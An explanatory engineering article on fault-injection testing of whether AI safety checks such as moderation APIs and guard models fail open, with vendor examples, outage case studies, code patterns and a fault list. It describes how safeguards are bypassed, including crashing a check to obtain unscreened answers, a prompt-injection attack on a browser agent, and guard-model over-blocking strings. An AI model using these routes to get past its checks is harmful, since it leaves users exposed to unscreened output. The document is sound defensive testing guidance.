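# Fault-injection testing of whether AI safety services fail open

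## Safety checks in the serving path, and what fault injection is

Besides relying on the main model to refuse harmful requests, many AI products send the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both to a separate safety check, which evaluates the text before anything reaches the user. The check may be a moderation API (a hosted service that scores text for categories such as violence or self-harm), a small classifier, or a guard model (a language model trained to evaluate another model's inputs and outputs).

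A safety check is also networked software, so it can time out, crash, or receive more requests than it can handle. The product then either stops the waiting request or lets it through unscreened, and often nobody has looked to see which. In fault-injection testing, engineers find out by deliberately breaking or delaying the check and watching what the rest of the product does. Outages of AI services are common enough for this to matter in practice. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites 173 ChatGPT outages in 2023, though that figure is for the whole product, not its safety checks.

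### One request through an example service

Take a simple chat service. The serving path is all the software that a request passes through between the user and the delivered answer, and here it has five steps:

1. A gateway, the server that receives every request and passes it to the services behind it, accepts the prompt.
2. The gateway sends the prompt to the input check and waits.
3. If the input check allows the prompt, the gateway forwards it to the main model, which writes an answer.
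4. The gateway sends the answer to the output check and waits again.
5. If the output check allows the answer, the gateway delivers it.

The service handles 10 million requests a day, or about 116 a second on average. One running copy of a check can process 100 requests a second, so the operator needs at least two copies of each check, with the gateway spreading the calls over them. The gateway waits at most 200 milliseconds for each check, so one that takes 300 milliseconds is no more useful than one that has crashed. Because the service reaches both checks through the same gateway, one fault there can make both unavailable.

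Commercial platforms have much the same layout. On Azure OpenAI, classifiers examine the prompt and the completion (the model's answer), according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. In Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the screening service Model Armor intercepts prompts before they reach a Gemini model and responses before they reach the customer's application. For agents, which call outside tools as they work, Microsoft also offers checks on the calls an agent proposes and on what the tools return. The example service has no tools, so it needs checks only on the prompt and the completion.

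### When no verdict comes

A verdict is the check's answer, allow or block. An error message, a garbled reply, silence, or an answer that arrives after the gateway has stopped waiting does not count as a verdict. When the check gives no valid verdict, a service fails open if it lets the request continue and fails closed if it stops the request. A degraded mode is a planned third response, such as using a simpler backup classifier or offering only prepared answers until the check is working again. An unscreened request is one that the service answered without obtaining and applying a valid verdict.

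Azure OpenAI responds differently when its content filter blocks text and when the filter fails to run. If the filter blocks a prompt, the caller gets an HTTP 400 error. If it blocks a completion, the response gives the content filter as the reason the text stopped. But if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The caller gets the text with the usual success code and finish reason, plus an error object in the filter results with a note that the contents are not filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for that object. The platform therefore fails open by documented design, but a product built on it may still fail closed if its code reads the error object and withholds the answer, so whether a product fails open has to be judged across the whole serving path.

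Whether a safety check fails open also depends on the fault, so saying that a product "fails open" is incomplete without specifying the fault. According to Google Cloud, its platform fails open, skipping Model Armor and continuing with the request, if Model Armor does not exist in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. But the same integration fails closed if the platform routes a request to a region that lacks the customer's Model Armor template (the file of filter settings). Permission and quota problems also still produce errors in blocking mode.

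If the example service's output check is unavailable for an hour at average traffic, a gateway that fails closed rejects about 417,000 requests, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Operators who choose to fail open usually have a number like this in mind.

The word "open" has a second meaning in this field. A circuit breaker is client code that stops calling a failing service for a while and returns a preset result instead. Engineers took the name from electrical work, where an open circuit carries no current, so an "open" circuit breaker is one that has stopped making calls. While the breaker is open, user requests pass if the preset result is "allow", which means the service fails open, and are stopped if it is "block", which means the service fails closed.

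An absent check is also different from a check that works but misjudges. If a guard model reads a disguised request for weapon instructions and allows it, its verdict is valid but wrong. Jailbreak research and accuracy benchmarks deal with errors of that kind, while fault injection deals with cases where nothing judged the text. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a check's classifier has crashed and the software around it still returns "allow", the reply looks like a verdict, but the check counts as absent because the classifier never judged the text.

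### From fault to failure

Researchers in dependable computing, the study of how far one can rely on a computer system, distinguish between faults, errors and failures. Yu and colleagues adopt a definition from earlier work in which a failure occurs when the delivered service deviates from the correct service. A fault is the root cause of a failure. In the usual scheme, a fault first causes an error, which is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure but has not yet done so. A fault can lie dormant for a long time, until the running code reaches it, and even then redundancy may mask the error before any user notices.

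Suppose the input check has a memory leak, which is a fault. After some days the process becomes very slow and requests pile up in its queue, which is an error. Once its replies take longer than 200 milliseconds, the check has failed. That failure is in turn a fault for the gateway, and the missing verdict in the gateway's memory is an error. If the gateway's code treats "no verdict" as "no objection", the user receives an unscreened answer, which is a failure of the chat service.

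This lets a tester start partway through the chain. To see what the gateway does, the tester can hold back the check's reply for more than 200 milliseconds instead of reproducing the memory leak.

The definition of failure also assumes that someone has specified what correct service is. An unfiltered completion from Azure OpenAI is consistent with Microsoft's documentation, which says this can happen, but it breaks the promise of a product owner who has told customers that every answer is screened. If nobody has specified what should happen when a check is lost, a test can record the behaviour but can't show whether it was correct.

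### Where the practice comes from

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protecting stored data. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. The system denies access by default and identifies the conditions under which it grants some. Saltzer and Schroeder credit this principle to E. Glaser in 1965. It is still taught, and Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), a set of slides for a computer security course, reproduces the original page.

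They argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to shut out people who should get in, and it is found quickly because they complain. A mistake in a mechanism that works by exclusion tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Most safety checks work by exclusion, because they look for a reason to block a text and pass it if they find none. A gateway can restore the safer default by delivering an answer only when it has received an explicit "allow", so that a missing verdict blocks the answer.

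Complete mediation, another principle on the same page, requires a system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A safety check is most likely to be missing at those times.

Engineers of physical machinery follow a similar rule. arc42, a project that publishes guidance for software architects, compares the 1975 principle to a valve that closes or a brake that engages when the power fails. Not everyone agrees that refusal is always the safe state. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that denying access may no longer be enough once software runs cars and planes. A chat service that refuses to answer seldom puts anyone in comparable danger, but the objection is relevant to products whose users depend on getting a reply.

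Fault injection developed in dependable computing. Builders of fault-tolerant hardware forced wrong signals onto the pins of chips to see whether the spare parts took over, and later researchers did the equivalent in software. Yu and colleagues describe it as deliberately introducing faults into a system to observe its behaviour and validate its fault tolerance. One software form they mention is API interception, where the tester catches a call between two programs and changes or drops it. This is the form closest to the halfway entry described above.

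Netflix made fault injection routine for large internet services. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how its engineers began with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines in the live service during working hours, when staff are there to respond. Later they also simulated the loss of a whole Amazon data-centre region and made chosen requests between internal services fail. Chaos engineering, as they call it, structures these tests as experiments. The engineers first pick a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour, called the steady state, which for Netflix is the number of users who start a video each second. They then inject a fault for an experimental group, leave a control group alone, and try to disprove the hypothesis that this number will stay the same in both groups.

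Their worked example is the bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. The engineers select a small percentage of users, divide them into two halves, and fail every bookmark request from one half. If the software handles the failure well, videos for that half start from the beginning, and both halves start about the same number of videos. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) compares a control phase with an experimental phase instead of comparing groups of users. Not everyone who uses the method tests on live traffic. In *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering in software delivery, steady states and hypotheses were among the most frequent concepts in the sources, and experiments in production appeared less often.

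The Netflix design gives the wrong result if it is applied unchanged to the example chat service. Suppose the steady state is answers delivered per second, and engineers make every call to the output check fail for the experimental group. If the gateway fails open, answers keep flowing at the usual rate, so the hypothesis holds and the unsafe service passes. If it fails closed, deliveries stop, so the hypothesis is rejected and the safe service fails. The design suits Netflix because Basiri and colleagues state that availability is the quality they care about most, and a video that starts from the beginning hurts nobody. A test of safety checks also needs another measure, such as the share of delivered answers for which the gateway held a valid verdict.

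Recent work on AI agents has the same emphasis as the older work. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injects timeouts, rate limits and truncated replies into the tools that language-model agents call, such as flight search or order lookup. A simple agent design recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and a more complex one that reflects on its own mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. The benchmark injects faults into tools but not into safety checks, and it scores agents on whether they finish the task, so an agent that lost its safety check and still booked the flight would count as a success.

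### Why ordinary testing leaves the question open

The code that decides what happens to a request without a verdict rarely runs. Suppose each check of the example service answers in time for 9,999 calls out of 10,000. A test suite that sends 500 prompts through the service then has about a 5 percent chance of triggering even one missing verdict from the input check. If that happens and the gateway fails open, the tester will most likely see a normal answer to a harmless prompt. In live traffic of ten million requests a day, the same rate leaves a thousand scattered requests without a verdict from that check.

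Programmers add to this by testing the happy path, the run through a program in which nothing goes wrong. Basiri and colleagues say the temptation to do so is very great, and cite a study that traced 92 percent of catastrophic system failures to bad handling of non-fatal errors. *Chaos Engineering of Ethereum Blockchain Clients* (2021) defines chaos engineering as a way to assess error handling by actively triggering failures.

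Accuracy benchmarks do not show whether a safety service fails open. A benchmark for a guard model sends it labelled texts and counts the correct verdicts, so the model has to be running. The benchmark also usually calls the model directly, bypassing the gateway, so the model can score well even if the gateway drops its verdicts whenever they arrive late. In the acceptance test in Google Cloud's documentation, the customer sends a prompt designed to violate the policy through the real serving path and checks that the reason for the block names Model Armor. This confirms that the two services are connected correctly while both are running. The instruction to skip Model Armor and continue takes effect only when Model Armor is missing or broken, so a customer who wants to see the result before an outage has to create that condition deliberately.

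## How the loss of a safety check becomes an approval

A request without a verdict may go through because the operator decided that it should, or because ordinary error-handling code happens to let it through without anyone having decided that. Tests have to find both cases. Documented decisions are easier to test because the tester knows which result to expect.

### Fail-open behaviour that suppliers document

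Microsoft and Google Cloud have both kept the fail-open behaviour described earlier. Microsoft still documented it in April 2026 and Google Cloud in October 2026. Google Cloud warned that the behaviour can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses.

What such a platform sends back affects how easily a product built on it can fail closed. In Microsoft's examples, a completion that passed every filter comes back with no moderation details, so the response lacks the explicit "allow" that fail-safe defaults require. The developer's code has to check for the error object that marks an unfiltered completion and treat its absence as approval.

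Code that looks for a filtering error under the wrong object name finds no error and delivers the unfiltered answer. Microsoft's documentation uses two names for the object that contains the error. Its Azure OpenAI page has `content_filter_results`, while an older page about its Foundry Models service has `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". Google Cloud documents a marker for a prompt that Model Armor blocked but none for a prompt that Model Armor never examined, and customers have to enable a separate logging service to see the screening results.

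### Products that leave the choice to the customer

TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* describes a commercial gateway where the customer picks one of three settings for each check. "Enforce" blocks the request if the check finds a violation or has an error itself. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets the request through if the check times out or its supplier has an outage. "Audit" only logs.

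TrueFoundry advises customers to start with Audit, then move to the middle setting, and to use Enforce when they need strict compliance. A team that stops at the middle setting has a product that fails open. The team won't discover this through ordinary tests, because the middle setting and Enforce both block violations as long as the check is running.

Cisco's DefenseClaw, which inspects the prompts and tool calls of coding agents, has separate settings for two kinds of fault. According to Cisco's *Fail modes*, one setting applies when the DefenseClaw gateway returns something unusable, such as malformed data or a reply without a decision. The other applies when the agent can't reach the gateway or gets a server error. Both are open by default. Cisco chose the second default because it considers a brief gap in inspection better than disabling a developer's tool every time a helper process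 restarts.

Even for "strict" production use by a single customer, Cisco recommends that only the first setting fail closed, so the agent still carries on if the gateway is unreachable. It recommends that both fail closed only for regulated systems that serve several customers and can't miss an inspection.

DefenseClaw also has an older setting called `fail_mode`, which defaults to "closed". Operators can still edit it, but the scripts that allow or block a tool call never read it. An auditor who checked only that setting in the configuration file would conclude that the system fails closed, when it fails open. Taking the gateway down and watching the next tool call would reveal the error in a minute.

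### What each policy costs

The argument for failing open is availability. Suppose the gateway and main model of the example chat service are together available 99.9 percent of the time, or down about 9 hours a year. If the service fails closed, it is also down whenever either of its two checks is down. If each check is available 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, the service's availability falls to 99.7 percent and its downtime rises to about 26 hours a year.

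Pan, an engineer, describes a typical case in the July 2026 blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*. The main model was healthy all night, but every user request failed for forty minutes because the safety classifier timed out and an exception handler turned each timeout into a refusal. The engineer who wrote the handler had never thought of it as a decision to fail closed.

The argument for failing closed is that a service that fails open can deliver answers its output check would have blocked. Suppose the check is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, affecting an average of 10,000 of the service's 10 million daily requests, and that it would have blocked one answer in 5,000. Failing open then lets about two such answers a day reach users, while failing closed rejects about 10,000 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless.

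These average figures make failing open look more reasonable than it is. Outages come in blocks, so the unscreened requests arrive together, and a user who notices that the filter is down can send many harmful prompts before it returns. An attacker who can crash or overload the check can also choose when that happens. The harm from failing open is also harder to undo, because a rejected user can try again later but nobody can take back a dangerous answer once the user has read it.

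An attacker can also exploit a product that fails closed. Pan cites research in which strings of about 30 characters caused Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, to wrongly block over 97 percent of the requests that contained them. The model still returned verdicts, though incorrect ones, so those requests would be blocked whether the product fails open or closed. But an attacker who can crash the check can shut down a product that fails closed and get unscreened answers from one that fails open.

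Pan advises deciding separately for each part of the product whether it should fail open. Pan argues that a coding assistant whose filter mostly catches accidentally pasted passwords may reasonably fail open for ten minutes, but that a chat product with children among its users, or a healthcare product whose filter enforces a legal requirement, should not. By the same reasoning, failing open is harder to justify for an agent that can move money than for a chat used for brainstorming.

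Degraded modes avoid some of the drawbacks of both policies. When the main check is lost, the gateway can switch to a smaller classifier on the same machine, a list of forbidden patterns, or stored verdicts for prompts it has already seen. The service stays up and screens at least some of what it delivers. However, these fallbacks are less accurate, and a pattern list will allow many texts that the guard model would have blocked. The fallback can also fail, so the operator has to specify and test a response to that failure too.

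### What operators decided after two outages

Google and Cloudflare each had to reconsider this trade-off after a check took down the service it was part of, although neither check screened text for an AI model.

On 12 June 2025 Google Cloud's Service Control, which checks API requests against quotas and policies, crashed in every region. Willison (2025) quotes Google's incident report, which traces the crash to new code without appropriate error handling. Google had released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the release because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. Then someone inserted a policy with blank fields, and the database copied it around the world within seconds. When Service Control read the blank fields, it tried to use data that did not exist and crashed repeatedly. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, gives the same account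 of the cause.

Google then decided that Service Control should fail open. It will divide Service Control into modules so that the service can still serve API requests if one check fails, according to an excerpt from Google's report on the status page of Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer.

Cloudflare, which routes and protects traffic for a large number of websites, had its outage on 18 November 2025. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that lists the inputs for its bot-detection classifier. The file now had more than 200 inputs, the most the software could load. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the effect depended on which software read the file:

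- The new version of its proxy, the software that forwards visitors' requests, returned server errors.
- The old version forwarded the requests but gave every one a bot score of zero. Customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots would therefore have turned away many human visitors.
- Cloudflare Access, a login service that depended on the proxy, showed an error page to people trying to log in, so nobody reached a protected application without authentication.

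In *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan from December, Cloudflare's engineers write that the sensible default would have been for the proxy to classify requests as passable and forward them. They commit to testing the failure modes of every system that handles traffic. Cloudflare also expected that customers of some services would be able to choose between failing open and failing closed.

Cloudflare (2026) says that under the resulting policy, its systems now use the last configuration that worked, which it calls failing stale. If they can't, each product fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. The bot classifier would keep its old file, or fail open if that file was missing too.

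Failing stale would also suit a safety check whose new model file or blocklist is corrupt, because the previous version can usually still judge new text. It doesn't help when the gateway can't reach the check at all.

An unscreened AI answer can do much more harm than a request that skips a quota check and uses capacity it perhaps should not have, so the two companies' decisions to fail open don't settle whether AI safety checks should. The two cases do show that a supplier's failure policy can change. A Cloudflare customer who tested the loss of the bot classifier on the new proxy in early November 2025 would have seen errors, while the same test would now show traffic passing with an outdated score or none. A product owner who relies on an outside check therefore has to repeat the test when the supplier changes its error handling.

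### Error handlers and default values

If nobody has chosen a policy, the code that runs after an error determines the outcome. Programmers often get such code wrong. The 92 percent figure that Basiri and colleagues cite comes from Yuan and colleagues' *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), an analysis of production failures in distributed data systems. Those systems had no guard models, so the figure doesn't measure how often safety checks fail open, but it is a reason to test the error handlers first.

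The most familiar mistake is a catch-all exception handler. An exception is the signal that a program raises when an operation fails, and a catch-all handler deals with every exception in the same way:

```
try:
    verdict = call_output_check(answer)
    if verdict == "block":
        return refusal
except any error:
    log("output check failed")
return answer
```

If the check times out, the program jumps from the second line to the `except` line, skipping the comparison with "block". It writes a log entry and continues to the last line, which returns the answer. The programmer probably added the handler so that a faulty check would not crash the whole service. The code would fail closed if `return answer` were inside the `try` block and ran only when the verdict was "allow", and if the function ended with `return refusal`.

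A default value can have the same effect without any exception. Many checks return a score instead of a word, and the calling code compares it with a threshold:

```
reply = call_output_check(answer)
score = reply.get("harm_score", default = 0)
if score > 0.8:
    return refusal
return answer
```

Suppose the classifier has crashed but the web server around it still returns an empty reply for each text. The reply has no harm score, so the program fills in zero, the score of a perfectly harmless text, and approves every text. Whether such a default fails open or closed depends on the direction of the scale. Cloudflare's accidental zero made visitors look like bots, so too many were blocked.

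### Replies that the code cannot parse

A guard model is a language model, so its verdict arrives as text that the program has to interpret. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined how 40 open-source agent systems handle replies from language models, and one of their examples is STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles. Before it starts, STORM asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate. The prompt tells the model to reply "Yes." if it is, and otherwise "No." with a reason. In simplified form, the code then does this:

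```
try:
    reply = ask_model("Is this topic appropriate? ...")
    if reply starts with "No":
        return rejection
except any error:
    return rejection
return "Approved"
```

STORM approves the topic unless the model's reply begins with "No", so it also approves when the reply is empty, starts with a lowercase "no", or is an apology from the model that it can't discuss the subject. The last case is the most awkward, because a model is most likely to refuse when the topic is harmful.

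The exception handler, however, fails closed. A tester who cut the connection to the model would see STORM reject the topic and might conclude that the gate is safe. To find the case where the gate fails open, the tester has to leave the connection intact and change the model's reply.

### Preset breaker results and streamed answers

A circuit breaker extends a short fault into a longer period without verdicts. Suppose the gateway of the example service uses one for the input check, with "allow" as the preset result:

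```
if breaker is open:
    verdict = "allow"
else:
    verdict = call_input_check(prompt)
```

Suppose also that the breaker opens after five failed calls and stays open for 30 seconds. The input check fails for one second. At 116 requests a second, that is enough to open the breaker. For the next 30 seconds the gateway approves about 3,500 prompts without calling the check, although the check is working again for nearly all of that time. The check's health monitor shows a one-second fault, and the check's logs don't include the prompts it never received.

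Streaming leads to unscreened answers in a different way. Many products show the answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it. To save time, some also run the input check in parallel with the model instead of waiting for the verdict first:

```
start call_input_check(prompt) in the background
for each piece of the answer:
    if the check has returned "block":
        stop
    send the piece to the user
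```

When the check works, the user sees a little text before a block takes effect. A model that writes 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second has written about ten by the time a 200-millisecond check returns. If the check hangs, "block" never arrives, so the loop sends the user the whole answer. The code approves the answer by default because it has no instruction for the case where the answer is complete and the verdict is still missing.

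TrueFoundry's gateway starts the model request while the input check is running, and cancels the request if the check finds a violation in time. A tester would want to delay the check until after the model has finished and see whether the gateway holds back the answer.

Streaming is harder for output checks, which usually need the complete text. TrueFoundry's gateway does not apply them to streamed answers, so a customer who switches on streaming loses the output check even though nothing has broken. Azure OpenAI filters streamed completions and sends each segment as soon as it is complete, until the filter detects something. Pan describes a compromise in which the gateway holds back a small group of tokens, checks them with some of the preceding text, and then releases them. A larger group gives the check more context but makes the user wait longer.

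### Verdicts that nobody reads

In the last accidental route the check works and returns the right verdict, but the program does not act on it:

```
decision = check_policy(action)
log(decision)
run(action)
```

Weng and colleagues found this in skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser. They planted instructions in the content the agent reads, to make it click on something its policy forbids. The policy code denied the click in every run, but the code that carries out actions never reads that decision, and the attack succeeded in four of five runs. The check still ran, but the request counts as unscreened because no part of the program applied the decision.

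A configuration setting can produce the same result. The documented command for switching on Google Cloud's project-wide Model Armor settings uses "inspect only" mode by default, and the customer has to run a second command to make it block. TrueFoundry's Audit setting works the same way. Both modes are sensible for a trial period, but they log correct verdicts that have no effect on what users receive.

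### One handler that disables the guards behind it

A product with several layers of protection can still fail open if the innermost layer hides its failures from the others. Weng and colleagues found an example in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. It has an optional policy enforcer, which uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model is supposed to answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user".

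The enforcer's code can return a decision at six points, and five of them allow the call. It returns "allow" if the model's reply is empty, if the code can't parse the reply, or if the request to the model fails. It can deny a call only when it can parse the reply. If a tool has no policy of its own, the model has to judge the call against an empty policy.

Two other guards in Gemini CLI should catch such failures, because both of them fail closed if a checker raises an exception. In simplified form, the relationship looks like this:

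```
function enforcer(tool_call):
    try:
        return ask_model_about(tool_call)
    except any error:
        return "allow"

function outer_guard(tool_call):
    try:
        return enforcer(tool_call)
    except any error:
        return "deny"
```

The last line never runs when the model is unavailable, because the enforcer catches the exception first and returns an ordinary "allow", which the outer guard can't distinguish from a real verdict. Someone who reviewed only the outer guard would find correct fail-closed code, and a test that replaced the enforcer with one that crashes would confirm it. A test shows that the system fails open only if it injects the fault at the call to the model.

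### How common these routes are

Weng and colleagues also provide the best available count. The 40 systems they studied contain 13.4 million lines of code and 496 call sites, where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. For each call site, they wanted to know which safeguards the program should have and which it does have. Missing safeguards are hard to find by reading code because nothing in the code marks where they should be.

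The researchers therefore used separate AI agents. One saw only a description of what the call is for and listed the safeguards the call needs. Another saw only the code and listed the safeguards it found. A third compared the two lists. Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgments in all, with high agreement among them.

The comparison produced 1,697 gaps, with 63 percent of the expected safeguards missing or incomplete. The researchers classified 146 of the gaps, at 128 call sites in 30 systems, as fail-open handling, where the program should reject an invalid reply but instead substitutes a default or passes the failure on as a normal result. They also labelled 130 gaps as conflicting, meaning that the code permits behaviour it should forbid. Of these, 57, or 44 percent, were cases of fail-open handling.

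Programmers' priorities may partly explain this. The systems contained 479 safeguards for handling errors and retrying failed calls, but only 114 that check whether a value belongs to an allowed set or range. Weng and colleagues conclude that such code does more to keep the program running than to limit what the model can do.

However, the 146 gaps cover every kind of model call, so they are not a count of safety checks that fail open. In one example, JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, makes no tool call if the model's reply lacks a "yes", so its default is to do less. Only 50 of the 496 call sites use a model to classify or score something and steer the program with the result, which is roughly what a safety check does. Some of those calls only judge whether an earlier step succeeded.

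The researchers traced each of the 1,697 gaps through the code to see whether a bad reply could cause harm. They found 290 to be technically exploitable, including 23 of the 146 fail-open gaps. For 22 of those 23, repairing the fail-open handling would not have affected the attack, because the harmful value got through for some other reason. For the remaining one, the repair would have made the attack harder but not impossible.

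These numbers are low partly because the researchers looked for harm that begins with an attacker who controls what the model reads, or with a mistake by the model itself, which leaves out timeouts and crashed servers. They also excluded gaps that appear only in a non-default configuration, which would seem to exclude Gemini CLI's optional enforcer. But if a team has switched the enforcer on and the model behind it goes down, every tool call the enforcer was supposed to judge would still be approved.

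## Which faults to inject, and where

STORM's gate fails closed on a lost connection but open on an unexpected reply, so a test needs more than one kind of fault. Testers also have to decide where in the serving path to inject each one.

It is practical to sort the list by what reaches the gateway rather than by cause, because the gateway's code can respond only to what reaches it. A crashed machine, a bad firewall rule and a failed software release may all reach it as a refused connection. One cause can also produce several symptoms. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,780 runs of groups of language-model agents that exchange messages, and found a many-to-many relation between the disturbance in the network and the fault that the receiving agent met. Knowing what caused the last outage therefore doesn't tell an operator which symptom the next one will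 produce.

### A fault list for one check

For the example chat service, whose gateway waits 200 milliseconds for each check, the list has thirteen entries:

| Fault | What reaches the gateway | Route to approval that it exercises |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | An immediate error, or nothing until the connection limit expires | Catch-all exception handler |
| Connection reset | A closed connection after the gateway has sent the text | Catch-all handler, often after an automatic retry |
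| Delay of 180 ms | A valid verdict, just in time | A second time limit elsewhere in the path |
| Delay of 220 ms | A valid verdict, just too late | Timeout handler; a late verdict that nobody reads |
| Hang | An open connection and no reply | Streamed answer that finishes before the verdict |
| Rate-limit or server error | An error code with an error message | Default score, if the code reads the message as a verdict |
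| Expired credentials | An error that no retry can cure | Handler for permanent errors; preset breaker result |
| Success code, empty body | A reply without a score | Default score |
| Success code, cut-off body | The beginning of a verdict | Parsing code that approves whatever it does not recognise |
| Success code, malformed body | Text that the program cannot parse | Inner handler that turns an error into "allow" |
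| Crash in mid-stream | Verdicts on the first segments, then silence | Streamed answer that continues without a check |
| Constant "allow" | A well-formed verdict | Approval that an inner component made up |
| Constant "block" | A well-formed verdict | Verdict that nobody applies |

A refused connection produces an error almost immediately, but if a firewall discards the packets, the client waits until its connection timeout expires. Many client libraries set that timeout separately from the one for replies, so a gateway that gives a check 200 milliseconds to reply may wait many seconds to connect. If the connection is reset, the check may already have judged the text, and it can log a block for an answer that the user received.

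The two delays fall on either side of the gateway's time limit for a single check. At 180 milliseconds the verdict arrives in time and the gateway should apply it, so a missing verdict points to another time limit. For example, if the gateway also allows 300 milliseconds for all screening, two checks that take 180 milliseconds each exceed that total although neither exceeds its own limit. At 220 milliseconds the verdict arrives after the gateway has given up. A badly written client that reuses the connection may read the late verdict as the reply to its next call, and the verdict on one user's harmless prompt would then approve another user's text.

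Total response time is a poor measure of a small delay's effect. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed one model call by one second in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software. The runs took 48 seconds longer on average, with a median increase of 14 seconds. The delay may have affected later steps, but runs of the same task also vary, so part of the increase may be chance.

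Injecting a hang tests whether the gateway has a working time limit. A reply that arrives at one byte every 100 milliseconds is also worth testing, because many HTTP clients apply the read limit to the gap between pieces of data and not to the whole reply. A 200-millisecond limit would then never expire.

Some client libraries raise an exception for HTTP 429 (too many requests) or 503 (service unavailable), while others return an ordinary response object and leave the caller to check the status code. A caller that doesn't check will read the error message as a verdict and may fill in a default score that means harmless. Expired credentials usually produce HTTP 401, which many programs handle in a separate branch for permanent errors. The program may keep taking that branch for days, until somebody renews the key.

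Bad replies with a success code need three variants because each variant takes a different path through the code. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, an empty object parses correctly and triggers the default values. A malformed object makes the parser raise an exception, which an error handler catches. A plain-text reply that breaks off early may trigger neither the defaults nor an exception. If STORM's model answers "No" and only the "N" arrives, the code doesn't find "No" at the start and approves the topic.

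Faults that leave a message empty or incomplete are easy to overlook. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7 percent of the failed runs they could fully trace gave no immediate sign of failure, but the share was 76.2 percent when the fault was a message with part of its content missing. Testers can use the injector in *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) as a model. It replaces an agent's tool result with one of four empty or incomplete replies, always with the success code HTTP 200 and never with an exception.

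To test a mid-stream crash, the tester kills the output check after it has approved the first few segments of an answer. If the remaining segments still reach the user, the gateway is treating approval of the first few segments as approval of the whole answer.

Making the check always return "allow" does not test the gateway's error handling, because "allow" is a valid response. This fault imitates a crashed classifier behind a working web server, or a component like Gemini CLI's enforcer that turns its own errors into approvals. The tester can detect it only by sending text that the check should have blocked. If the check is made to always return "block", the tester can send an ordinary prompt instead of harmful text. If an answer comes back, the serving path does not apply the check's verdict.

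How long a fault lasts also determines which code it reaches. AgentChaos, a fault-injection tool for language-model agents by Tan and colleagues (2026), has four patterns: one call fails, the first three calls fail, each call fails with a probability of 30 percent, or every call fails. If the gateway's circuit breaker opens after five failed calls in a row, the first two patterns never open it, and under the third, any given run of five calls has about a 0.2 percent chance of all failing. Retries also hide random faults. If the gateway tries three times, a 30 percent failure rate leaves only 2.7 percent of requests without a verdict. The tester has to make every call fail to see the breaker's preset result.

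### Injection points from the inside out

The innermost injection point is the function call. In a unit test, which runs one piece of code on its own, a programmer replaces `call_output_check` with a stub that raises an exception or returns a prepared reply. This tests the code immediately around the call. The test takes milliseconds and gives the same result every time, so it suits the many odd replies on the list.

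Its weakness is that the programmer decides what the failure looks like. A stub that raises a tidy `TimeoutError` never tests the real client's timeout. The real library may raise a different exception that the handler doesn't catch, or it may wait for ever because nobody set a limit. Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, has an example that works at nearly the same level:

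```
effects={"tool_effects": {"get_weather": [Timeout()]}}
```

This setting makes the tool `get_weather` fail while the agent answers a question about the weather. `Timeout()` cancels the tool call and returns an error, so no client waits. The plugin can break tools and model outputs, but its model effects apply to every model at once. A team could most easily use it on a safety check that the agent calls as a tool.

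The tool's name in the configuration also has to match the function's name exactly. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a similar risk in its evaluation software, where a mistyped server name would have silently dropped a verifier (the code that judges a run) and could have turned a failure into a pass. The researchers found no such error among their 76 verifiers, but they added a guard that stops the run if one occurs. Fault-injection software needs the same guard, because it may never inject a fault whose target is misspelled.

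A wrapper around the client library is one step further out. AgentChaos intercepts `httpx.send`, the function that sends web requests in a widely used Python library. The agent's own retry and parsing code then runs as it would in production. But httpx measures its time limits below that function, so the wrapper has to imitate a timeout, just as a stub does. It also misses calls the program makes through other libraries.

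MCP-Injector, the tool in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), sits at a similar point for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. One of its faults, the null fault, passes each reply on unchanged. A tester can compare a run with the null fault to a run without the injector to see whether the injector itself disturbs the system.

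A network proxy is a separate program between the gateway and the check. The gateway's real client connects to it, so the test includes the client's own timers and retries. Toxiproxy, an open-source proxy built for testing, can delay, stall, reset or cut off a connection. It doesn't interpret the web requests in the traffic it carries, so it can't return a 429 error or change a verdict. Envoy does interpret web requests, and it can delay a set share of them or answer them with a chosen error code. It often runs in a service mesh, a layer of proxies that carries traffic between an operator's services, where engineers can inject faults without installing anything new. For empty or constant verdicts, it is usually simpler to point the gateway at a small fake server that replies in the check's format.

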